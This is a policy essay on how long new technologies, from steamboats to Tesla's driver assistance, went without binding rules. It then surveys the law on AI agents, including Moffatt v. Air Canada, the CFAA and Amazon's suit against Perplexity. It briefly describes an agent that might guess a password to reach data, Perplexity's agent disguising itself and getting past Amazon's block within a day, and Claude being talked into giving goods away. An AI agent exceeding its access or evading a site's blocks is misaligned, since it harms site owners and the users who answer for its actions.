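Tesla avoided California's testing permits by arguing that its software needed a human supervisor, an argument that had failed for Uber. The software, called Full Self-Driving, can steer, brake and change lanes on city streets, but the customer must watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers class this as Level 2 driver assistance, on a scale from 0 to 5. California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes systems that a human must supervise, so Tesla could sell the software to the public without a testing permit or the reports that come with one. The DMV had rejected Uber's argument because Uber was testing technology meant to drive alone. Tesla also promised future autonomy, but it told the state that the software customers already had only assisted the driver.

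The classification attributes driving to the user, much as Sony attributed copying to owners of its video recorders. This approach has worked best in criminal law. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, ran a red light near Los Angeles and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter and did not charge Tesla.

It has protected Tesla less well elsewhere. Federal safety regulators can order a recall no matter who is legally driving, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because Full Self-Driving could, among other faults, roll through stop signs. In August 2025 a Miami jury decided a case over the death of Naibel Benavides, who was killed by a Tesla on Autopilot after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The driver admitted fault, but the jury found that Tesla had sold a defective system and failed to warn users properly.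 It held Tesla one-third responsible and awarded about $243 million against the company, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

### Whether an intermediary helped

| Technology | Who answers for it | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trading programs | The broker whose code is on the order | Automatic checks before each order |
| Web crawlers | The company running the crawler | Court order, if the website owner sues |
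| Ticket bots | Whoever gets round the limits, and possibly Ticketmaster | FTC or state lawsuit afterwards |
| Commercial drones | The pilot and operator | A test before the first flight |
| Driverless cars in California | The company with the permit | Permit that the state can suspend |
| Tesla's driver assistance | The human driver, with Tesla sometimes sharing the damages | Recalls and lawsuits |

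Regulating through an intermediary worked best in the stock market. Every order already had to go through a broker, and the SEC could inspect brokers without tracing the author of each algorithm. A broker can also lose its own money if a customer cannot cover their losses, so it has a reason to check orders even without an inspection. Ticketmaster is also an intermediary, but it can earn a second fee when a ticket broker exceeds the purchase limits and resells the tickets. It has less reason to enforce those limits unless a court makes it liable, and Congress did not state its duty to do so as plainly as the SEC stated the stockbroker's duty to check orders.

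There is less evidence that an intermediary makes rules arrive sooner. The SEC adopted its rule within ten months of proposing it, but by then naked access had grown to a large share of the market in plain view of the exchanges. Ticketmaster was operating throughout the years before Congress passed a law on ticket bots.

Officials can act faster when a company needs a permit. California took a week to stop Uber's self-driving cars and 22 days to suspend Cruise, while the FAA spent more than three years pursuing the drone pilot Raphael Pirker and collected $1,100. Tesla's customers have no testing permit for the state to suspend, so when the DMV objected to Tesla's claims about its software, it had to bring a case over misleading advertising. The case began in 2022 and ended in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using the name Autopilot in its California marketing. Tesla kept its licence to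 sell cars, and its customers could go on using the software.

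## How long the gaps lasted and which company strategies worked

The median gap between the first sale and the first binding rule was seven years across 17 cases. The gaps ranged from a few weeks for scooters in San Francisco to 31 years for steamboat boilers.

The numbers in brackets below are years since the first sale. Each is the difference between two calendar years, so it could be off by almost a year. Where the federal government eventually wrote the main rules, the federal rule counts, not earlier state laws. In matters left to the states, the first state to act counts. The "working rule" is the first rule that changed the disputed practice for most of the companies or users concerned.

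| Case | First sale | First serious harm or dispute | First binding rule | Working rule | Who acted, and how | What became of the companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scooters, San Francisco | 2018 | 2018 | 2018 (0) | 2018 (0) | City: permits | First permits went to two companies that had waited |
| Legal highs, Britain | 2009 | No clear date | 2010 (1) | 2016 (7) | Government and Parliament: single bans, then a blanket ban | More than 300 shops closed or stopped selling |
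| Napster | 1999 | 1999 | 2001 (2) | 2001 (2) | Federal court: ruling | Bankrupt |
| Aereo | 2012 | 2012 | 2014 (2) | 2014 (2) | Supreme Court: ruling | Bankrupt |
| Home rental, New York | 2008 | No clear date | 2010 (2) | 2023 (15) | State: ban; city: registration | Airbnb survived but lost most short-term listings there |
| Auction crawlers | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 (3) | 2000 (3) | Federal court: order | Bidder's Edge had to stop querying eBay |
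| Ride-hailing, California | 2010 | 2010 | 2013 (3) | 2013 (3) | State commission: new licence | Uber and Lyft kept their business |
| Self-driving tests, California | 2009 | None before the rule | 2012 (3) | 2014 (5) | Legislature and vehicle department: permits | Waymo grew; Cruise lost its permits |
| Radio broadcasting | 1920 | 1926 | 1927 (7) | 1927 (7) | Congress: licensing commission | Zenith and the networks prospered |
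| Daily fantasy sports | 2009 | 2015 | 2016 (7) | 2016 (7) | State legislatures: licences | FanDuel and DraftKings became the largest online bookmakers |
| Intoxicating hemp | 2018 | No clear date | 2025 (7) | Pending | Congress: narrower definition | Still lobbying |
| E-cigarettes | 2007 | 2009 | 2016 (9) | 2020 (13) | FDA: approval for each product | Juul survived but lost most of its value |
| Stablecoins | 2014 | 2022 | 2025 (11) | Pending | Congress: reserve rules | Tether grew; Terraform collapsed |
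| Online sales tax | 1995 | Older than Amazon | 2008 (13) | 2018 (23) | States: tax laws; Supreme Court: ruling | Amazon lost its tax advantage and kept growing |
| Ticket bots | 2002 | 2010 | 2016 (14) | None yet | Congress: ban | Prosecution for Wiseguy, fines for others |
| Cable television | 1948 | 1960 | 1966 (18) | 1978 (30) | FCC: import limits; Congress: compulsory licence | Reached most television households |
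| Steamboat boilers | 1807 | 1816 | 1838 (31) | 1852 (45) | Congress: inspections | Owners kept operating |

Some of these dates are debatable. Mephedrone became popular in Britain in 2009, but shops had sold other legal highs before that. The start date for driverless rides is Google's first road tests rather than the first sale. Cable companies faced a freeze on imported stations from 1966, but the main dispute was over payments, which began in 1978. E-cigarette makers came under the FDA's rule in 2016 but did not have to apply for approval until 2020.

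This comparison leaves out Sony's video recorder because the Supreme Court found it lawful, and commercial drones because they needed authorisation from the start. The gap for naked access to stock exchanges has no clear start date, and the gaps for sports contracts and most crypto tokens are still open.

### How the median moves

In 12 of the 17 cases, a dated harm or dispute came before the first rule. The median time to the first rule in those 12 cases is also seven years from the first sale, but only two and a half years from the first harm or dispute. Lawmakers therefore look much quicker when the gap is measured from when they had a clear reason to act.

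If the gap is measured to the first working rule, the median stays at seven years, but the average rises from just under eight years to at least 12. In seven cases, the first rule worked more or less at once. Five others went at least ten more years without a working rule: steamboats, cable, online sales tax, home rental and ticket bots, which still do not have one.

Whether to count state rules or only federal ones matters just as much. Alabama required steamboat inspections in 1826, some states banned e-cigarette sales to minors from 2010, and New York licensed crypto businesses from 2015. If those count as first rules, the median gap falls from seven years to three.

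Researchers have found similar differences in much larger samples. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and medical journals for drugs that companies or regulators had taken off the market because of side effects. The median time from a drug's first sale to its first withdrawal in any country was 18 years, and the median time from the first report of the harmful reaction to that withdrawal was six years. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were ten years and three. In both groups, the first interval is about three times as long as the second, roughly the same ratio as for the 12 technologies.

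Reports of harm came sooner for more recent drugs, but earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. The evidence was often weak, with individual case reports the best available in 71 per cent of withdrawals. The study leaves out harmful drugs that were never withdrawn, so it cannot show how long a typical dangerous drug stays on sale.

Delays can be long even after officials have agreed that something is dangerous. The European Union keeps a list of chemicals "of very high concern" and selects some of them to phase out. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* calculated that the phase-out came about seven years after listing on average, rising from 6.5 years for chemicals listed from 2008 to 2010 to 7.7 years for those listed from 2011 to 2013.

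The first recorded harm from pollution may come long after the pollution begins. *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025) reviewed 101 publications on such delays. One study it cites found that the number of threatened and extinct species in Europe typically lagged economic activity by about a century. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* traces four cases from the first sign of damage to the first restrictions, including a drug that poisoned vultures and a chemical that killed salmon. The delays lasted from years to several decades, partly because scientists had to work out what was killing the animals. This problem didn't arise for most of the 17 technologies, because it was obvious who had caused the harm, as with scooters left on the pavement.

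### What closed a gap sooner

Organised and wealthy victims usually got faster results. The median gap was three years in the eight cases where an established industry or a government bore much of the loss, and seven years in the other nine. But film studios waited 30 years for cable companies to pay them, and states waited 23 years for the Supreme Court to let them tax online sales properly. In both disputes, the newcomers had earlier won in the Supreme Court, so the studios needed Congress to change the law and the states needed the Court to overrule itself. Record companies and broadcasters only had to persuade judges that existing law covered Napster and Aereo, and they stopped both in about two years. The people harmed by legal highs and scooters were scattered, yet the first rules still came within about a year.

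In what Biber and colleagues call an End-run, the legal gap could close quickly because officials can apply an existing law, or slowly because the company can challenge them in court. The seven cases that were mainly End-runs (legal highs, Napster, Aereo, home rental, ride-hailing, e-cigarettes and cable) had gaps with a median length of two years, against seven years for the other ten cases. The two End-run gaps that closed most slowly were in e-cigarettes and cable, where the newcomers won their main court cases.

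How long a gap lasted depended most on which level of government closed it. Courts closed three gaps in a median of two years, and states and cities closed six in a median of three. National legislatures and agencies took a median of ten years to close the other eight, although Britain banned mephedrone in about one. The comparison makes states look faster than they typically are, because the first of 50 states to act is likely to act early. Early local rules can also be weak, as New York's 2010 ban on short rentals was.

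Visible harm was a better predictor of how soon a rule would work than of how soon one would arrive. San Francisco's scooter rule worked at once, but New York took 13 years to enforce its ban on short rentals against hosts it could not see. Steamboats are the main exception, since an effective law took 45 years even though everyone could see the explosions.

A single disaster helped most when a bill was already close to passing. The *Moselle* explosion got a steamboat bill through the House after the Senate had passed it, but earlier explosions led to no federal law. Terraform and FTX collapsed in 2022, but the stablecoin law took three more years.

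These explanations overlap too much to separate with only 17 cases. Napster and Aereo, for example, were both End-runs, had wealthy opponents and lost in court.

### Why agencies with power still wait

Agencies that already had authority did not reliably act faster. California's utilities commission wrote ride-hailing rules in three years, but the FDA took seven to extend its tobacco powers to e-cigarettes. The SEC relied on lawsuits over crypto tokens for years, and the CFTC let sports contracts trade.

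Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, blames legal procedure and politics for these gaps. A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, answer public comments, estimate the rule's costs and benefits, and defend it in court. Each step requires evidence that may not exist for a new product. A company can also flood the agency with comments, knowing that a court may strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer them. The agency therefore waits for better evidence. Meanwhile the industry grows and gains allies, so by the time the agency can justify a rule, it may lack the political power to impose one.

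E-cigarettes fit this account well. But most brokers supported the aim of the SEC's rule on naked access, and the agency adopted the rule within a year. Procedure seems to delay rules most when the affected companies fight them.

An agency's powers also matter. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026) compares gene therapies with connected and self-driving vehicles. Gene therapies fitted the FDA's existing approval process, so the agency could keep one off the market simply by not approving it. Authority over vehicles is split between federal safety agencies, state licensing departments, road authorities and the police. Unlike the FDA, an agency that can only write rules can't keep a product off the market while it decides.

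Wansley proposes letting agencies temporarily ban a risky new technology outside official experiments. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start writing a rule or lift the ban. Wansley accepts that this would not work for harms that take decades to appear. A more modest option is the "good cause" exception, which lets an agency skip the usual public consultation in urgent cases. Lin's *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* recommends it for technologies that will be hard to remove once people depend on them.

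### Informal threats and binding rules

An agency can also issue warnings instead of rules. In his 2011 essay *Agency Threats*, the law professor Tim Wu argued that when an agency does not yet understand a new product, guidance documents and warning letters are more flexible than formal rules and less likely to lock in a mistake. Brito (2014) points out that such threats are unenforceable, and that agencies often choose informal methods to avoid White House review.

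Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, makes a different objection, that temporary warnings tend to become permanent. He compares the FDA's treatment of medical software with the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) treatment of the internet. Both agencies began with informal threats, but only the FCC later turned them into binding rules and enforced them.

*The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014), also by Cortez, describes how the FDA let a radiation machine called the Therac-25 onto the market as "substantially equivalent" to an existing machine, although no earlier radiation machine had depended so heavily on software. The Therac-25's maker had replaced the hardware safety devices used in earlier models with software. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave some cancer patients up to 100 times the intended dose.

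The FDA published a draft policy on medical software in 1987 and updated it in 1989. The agency promised to apply the least regulation needed for safety, and exempted software that left a competent person enough time to check its advice. A program that recommended a dose well in advance might be exempt, but the FDA would worry more about one that told a nurse to inject it immediately. The agency never finalized the policy and withdrew the draft in 2005 without replacing it, but lawyers kept using it to advise clients because they had little other guidance. Between 2009 and 2011, *The New York Times* documented several hundred serious injuries from newer radiation machines, involving both software faults and user mistakes.

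Cortez does not show that binding rules would have prevented those injuries, and the FDA continued to regulate individual devices, including many that contained software. But the history supports his narrower point that an agency can leave an informal policy in place for decades while the technology changes completely. The FDA still relies heavily on guidance. *What FDA Guidance Means For Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) reports that the agency issued two more final guidance documents at the start of 2026.

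The FCC's later experience weakens the case for binding rules over threats. Its rules stopped internet providers from blocking lawful websites, among other things. An appeals court struck down most of them in 2014, and another court struck down a later version in January 2025. A threat may lose force over time, but companies can challenge a binding rule in court, especially if Congress has not clearly given the agency power to make it.

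Cortez recommends that agencies use threats only briefly, before binding action. An agency worried about acting too soon can experiment with the timing of its rules or with milder enforcement rather than abandon rules altogether. A temporary rule, for example, would force officials to review it when it expired. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* similarly recommends periodic review as the normal approach to new technologies.

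The strongest objection to early rules is that they can do damage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislators who feel they must "do something" about a new technology are likely to cause harm by passing laws specific to it. The 2012 law that stopped the FAA from regulating hobby drones is a good example, because cheap camera drones became popular soon afterwards. Broad wording can last longer, though it doesn't prevent disputes. Congress wrote "any device or process" into copyright law in 1976 to deal with cable, and the Supreme Court used the same Act against Aereo 38 years later. But courts still had to decide how the Act applied to video recorders and to Cablevision's remote storage.

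### Which strategies paid

Companies often combined strategies, so any ranking is partly a judgement. The one below runs from the best record to the worst.

| Strategy | Notable success | Notable failure | What it needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting a legal definition | Online retailers avoided collecting most sales tax for at least 13 years | Telegram had to return more than $1.2 billion | Courts that accept the company's reading |
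| Mobilising users | Virginia backed down over Uber within 48 hours | Uber and Lyft lost a public vote in Austin | Loyal customers and elected officials |
| Seeking permission first | Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week | New Zealand cancelled every approval for its new drugs | Officials willing to approve, and lasting trust |
| Election spending | Uber and others won Proposition 22 | The Clarity Act stalled in the Senate | A vote that advertising or donations can sway |
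| Attribution to the user | Sony kept selling video recorders | Aereo went bankrupt | Lawful users, or little control over them |
| Growing first, without political support | Juul stayed on sale for ten years before approval | Napster closed after two years | A slow regulator and no one able to sue |

Fitting a product to a legal definition mostly gives a company time before the law changes. Fantasy sports companies relied on a definition until states legalised their contests, while hemp companies had seven years before Congress narrowed the definition of hemp. Mobilising users can change the law itself, but the result may not last. New York froze most new ride-hailing licences three years after Uber's supporters defeated a similar plan.

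Companies that attributed the conduct to their users have won about as often as they have lost. Fortnightly, Teleprompter, Sony, Cablevision and, in the European Union, Airbnb succeeded with this strategy. Napster, Grokster, Aereo and Uber's European business failed. Congress later reversed the Fortnightly and Teleprompter victories. The effect of election spending is harder to judge, because a candidate may lose for many reasons, and a politician who supports an industry may have agreed with it before the spending.

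Companies that seek permission first lose time and revenue. The economist Ariel Stern studied pioneering medical devices, which take longer to get approved than later devices of the same kind. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports her estimate that the delay costs their makers about 7 per cent of a product's expected lifetime revenue. The legal scholar Ranchordas describes how Dutch officials, insurers and the makers of the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle, argued for almost six years before the Netherlands authorised it. They tried to fit it into existing categories such as bicycle or motorcycle.

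Prediction markets offer the closest comparison between asking regulators for permission and launching without it. Kalshi got a federal licence before it opened, while Polymarket opened without one and lost several years of legal access to American customers. By late 2025 investors valued both companies in the billions, and Kalshi somewhat more highly. The difference in valuation is too small to show which strategy was better, because the companies also differed in products and customers.

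### Companies, business models and the public

A company can outlive the business model that started the dispute. Amazon grew after it gave up its tax advantage, and Airbnb survived New York's registration law even though most of its short-term listings there disappeared. A type of product can also survive the decline of a company that offered it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, but Waymo's still carry passengers. Juul lost most of its value while teenagers who still vaped moved to other brands. An investor in Cruise or Juul would call the strategy a failure, even though robotaxis and e-cigarettes survived.

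A company's success does not show that the public benefited. Uber gave passengers a better service, but it also added to congestion and helped ruin people who had borrowed to buy taxi medallions. DraftKings became very successful although most of its early players lost money. No common measure exists for comparing cheaper taxi rides with medallion owners' debts.

The length of a gap is also a poor measure of harm. Steamboat travel was becoming much safer per mile long before Congress passed an effective law. Commercial drones had no gap, but businesses lost years of fairly safe work while they waited for a general rule.

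### The companies nobody remembers

Famous survivors are easier to find than companies that a city closed in their first month, which may have left little record. If ten companies that were each closed within a year were added to the 17 cases, the median gap would fall from seven years to two. If the additions were instead ten activities that had gone without a rule for more than 13 years, and that nobody had written about because nothing dramatic happened, the median would rise to 13. Adding only the two known open gaps, for sports contracts and for most crypto tokens, would leave the median at seven however long they last.

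Studies of regulatory failure have a similar problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects experts' case studies of 14 hazards, with the dates of the early warnings and what officials did about them. Its sequel notes that people had often ignored clear evidence of harm. These cases can show how warnings go unheeded but not how often, because nobody was looking for cases where prompt action prevented a disaster.

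The cases also come mostly from the United States, where a company that loses in one state can move to another and courts can overturn an agency's rules. They are not independent either, because companies and governments learned from earlier cases. Aereo built its system around Cablevision's court victory, and Uber started using unlicensed drivers after Lyft did. New York made Airbnb check its hosts' registrations after San Francisco had shown that this worked, so Airbnb's defeat in one city made its defeat in the next more likely.

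## The law AI agents started from and the first court rulings, 1999 to 2026

AI agents, like most earlier technologies, went on sale without anyone's approval, but plenty of existing law applied to them. US law lets agents make binding contracts and forbids people to use them to hack. It is much less clear who is responsible when an agent does something nobody asked for.

### Contracts made by software

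The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts an action or responds to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. A program and a person can also form a contract. Congress passed a similar federal rule in 2000, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

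Most software agents in 1999 followed fixed instructions, such as reordering stock when it ran low. But the drafters' official commentary anticipated software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts free to read the definition to cover it. Contract law therefore permits an AI agent to buy things, and the person using it normally has to pay for them.

Mistakes by agents are harder to resolve. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for four boxes of printer paper and it orders 400. The Act lets people cancel an order if they mistyped a number on a seller's automated site and the site gave them no chance to correct it, but it has no such rule for a mistake by the buyer's software. The owner would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is difficult to use unless the seller had reason to know something was wrong.

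In April 2017, a fault on Quoine, a crypto exchange, led to automated trades in which a trading firm, B2C2, sold ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the contracts were valid. Because B2C2's program had only followed its instructions, the judges asked what its programmer had known when he wrote them, and found no sign that he expected to profit from other people's mistakes. That method is hard to apply to an AI agent, which may agree to a price that no programmer considered.

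### Blaming the chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's actual policy, stated on another page of the site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

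In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agent that issued the ticket.

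California put a similar principle into a statute that took effect on 1 January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants are not automatically liable, because they can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and whether somebody else was partly at fault.

### Harm that nobody predicted

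Foreseeability matters most in negligence, the branch of tort law that covers carelessness. An injured person must usually show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen that kind of harm. Foreseeability is hard to show when an agent causes the harm, because its developer built it to find its own way to a goal. The lawyer Matthew Scherer illustrated the problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) with a cancer program that found useful warning signs in the tissue around tumours, where pathologists had not expected them. A system that finds its own solutions can also find harmful ones that its makers did not expect.

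*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and offered to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

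Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact events, so it matters little that nobody could have predicted the fish. After those experiments, a company that gives an agent a budget can hardly claim it had no idea that customers might talk the agent into giving things away. Each well-known failure makes it harder for the next company to argue that similar harm was unforeseeable.

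Two remaining obstacles make liability for negligence uncertain for many of an agent's acts. A court must decide what a careful developer or user would have done, with little settled practice for comparison. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, and those are the most likely result when an agent shops or pays bills badly.

### Hacking without a hacker

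The main US law against computer hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. A person who tells an agent to break into a rival's server plainly has that intent and is using the agent as a tool.

The result is less clear if a user asks an agent to find a supplier's prices and the agent guesses a password to get them. The user did not ask the agent to break in and may not know that it did. The developer may never have heard of the supplier. The agent is not a person, so it cannot commit a crime. A human employee who did the same thing could be committing an offence, but here a prosecutor may find nobody with the necessary intent. A user who watched the agent do it once and then sent it back would have a weaker defence.

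### What Section 230 was for

Developers might also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. A New York court had ruled the year before that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a customer's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A rival that moderated nothing had escaped liability in 1991. Congress did not want to punish services for removing offensive material, so it barred courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides.

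Section 230 protects a website that hosts a false restaurant review. It fits an AI agent much less well, because paying for a hotel room or deleting a file is not publishing. A company also loses the immunity for material it helped to create, and an AI developer arguably helps to create whatever its agent writes. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, said in 2023 that it should not cover generative AI.

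The best argument for immunity comes from the section's definitions, which include software that picks, analyses or digests content. The developer of an agent that merely passes on someone else's false hotel review might therefore be immune. If the agent then books the hotel for the wrong dates, the developer would need a different defence.

### A shopping assistant on Amazon

The first important American case about an AI agent's actions concerned whether the agent could shop at Amazon. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that carries out tasks. A customer who was logged in to Amazon could ask the assistant to find and buy a product. The assistant took screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions on where to go next.

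Amazon had warned Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be welcome in the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon had asked in August for the agent to identify itself, and Perplexity had refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, but within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

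Perplexity called the letter a threat to all internet users (Digital Commerce 360, 2025) and said it never stored customers' Amazon passwords on its own servers. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon had a financial reason to object, since advertisements have little effect on an agent that goes straight to the requested item.

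Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Maxine Chesney, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both. Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*). The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it later that month (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

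Chesney relied on a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision about Power Ventures, whose website let people manage several social networks in one place. Users had given the company their Facebook passwords. Facebook told the company to stop, and the court held that by continuing it had accessed Facebook's computers without authorisation, even though it had its users' permission. On that reasoning, an Amazon customer could not authorise Perplexity's agent once Amazon had objected.

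### Who entered Amazon's computers?

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Chesney had focused on whether Perplexity had permission. The appeals court first considered whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all, and decided it probably had not.

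The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). That alone does not settle the case, because a tool can belong to the customer or to Perplexity, and Perplexity's servers were directing it.

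The Ninth Circuit reasoned that to access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers communicated with the customer's computer, and only the customer's browser exchanged data with Amazon. The customer had therefore accessed Amazon with Perplexity's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that this distinguished Perplexity from Power Ventures, whose own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

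The judges also worried that ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime if using the assistant without Amazon's permission counted as hacking. The CFAA is a criminal law, and courts resolve real doubts about such laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. It had complained, for instance, that the assistant might not choose the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

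Perplexity had won by arguing that the user was the one acting, an argument that succeeded for the cable company Fortnightly and failed for Aereo. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, compares it to the Cablevision case, in which the customer made the recording by pressing the button. He contrasts the ruling with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. RMG's customers apparently ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them. Goldman expects courts to examine how much each AI company does for its users, to treat the company as the one acting once that help passes some unknown point, and to reach inconsistent results.

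### What the court left undecided

The court limited its ruling to the CFAA and the California law, and to the facts before it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had lost the $5,000 that a CFAA claim requires, or whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. The court was only predicting who would probably win, so a trial could still produce a different result.

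The agent's design could matter a great deal. The court said that direct communication between the AI company's servers and the shop's, or closer control by the developer, might change the outcome. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, communicated with shops directly because its browser ran on OpenAI's computers instead of the customer's. A developer can reduce its risk under the CFAA by routing traffic through the customer's computer instead, much as Aereo chose its aerials to fit the Cablevision ruling, and a customer buying the same batteries from the same shop may notice no difference between the two designs.

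The ruling may also shift legal risk to customers. If it is the customers who access Amazon, they also agreed to its terms, and the court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still use those terms to regulate access. A retailer rarely wants to sue its own customers, but it can close their accounts.

### Amazon turns to contract law

In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that website owners were entitled to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", and that the panel had ignored both the lower court's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

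On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on how Comet works, so proof that the court had the facts wrong could reopen the question of access.

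Contract law may work better for Amazon than the CFAA. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a data company, was probably not breaking the CFAA by copying public profiles from LinkedIn. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban. But a contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, so the customers' agreement to Amazon's terms does not automatically bind Perplexity.

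Amazon has also continued to block agents itself. On 20 September it blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon compared agents to food-delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also complained that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant could use passwords without seeing them. Amazon can block an agent without a court's approval, but Perplexity had got around an earlier block within a day.

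### Why the EU's AI Act fits agents poorly

The European Commission proposed a law specifically for AI in April 2021, before agents were in wide use, and it came into force in August 2024. Most agents fall within its definition of an AI system, but most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning safety-related products and systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the courts. An agent sold for general office work isn't necessarily high-risk. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

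Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that fit agents poorly: a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, its risks stay fairly stable, and distinct people or companies fill each role. For example, a small firm might buy an agent to manage its calendar and later tell it to fill a vacancy. The agent might then find a CV-screening tool online and rank the applicants. The Act classes selecting job applicants as a high-risk use, but nobody sold the agent for that purpose. If the firm has changed the agent's intended purpose, the Act may treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system, with duties it has no technical means to fulfil. The agent's developer could fulfil more of those duties but may not know what the firm did.

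Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar problem with supervision. The Act calls for humans to oversee high-risk systems, but people buy agents largely so that they don't have to supervise the work. National authorities and the EU's AI Office split enforcement, which could slow their response when an agent combines a model, software and online tools from different companies.

The Act does more about the models that agents run on. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out detailed measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Criticism of the high-risk rules is based mainly on their text, since nobody has had to comply with them yet. Regulators may find workable ways to interpret the rules, but for now the Act leaves many ordinary uses of agents open.

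### Liability without carelessness

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may affect agents sooner. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

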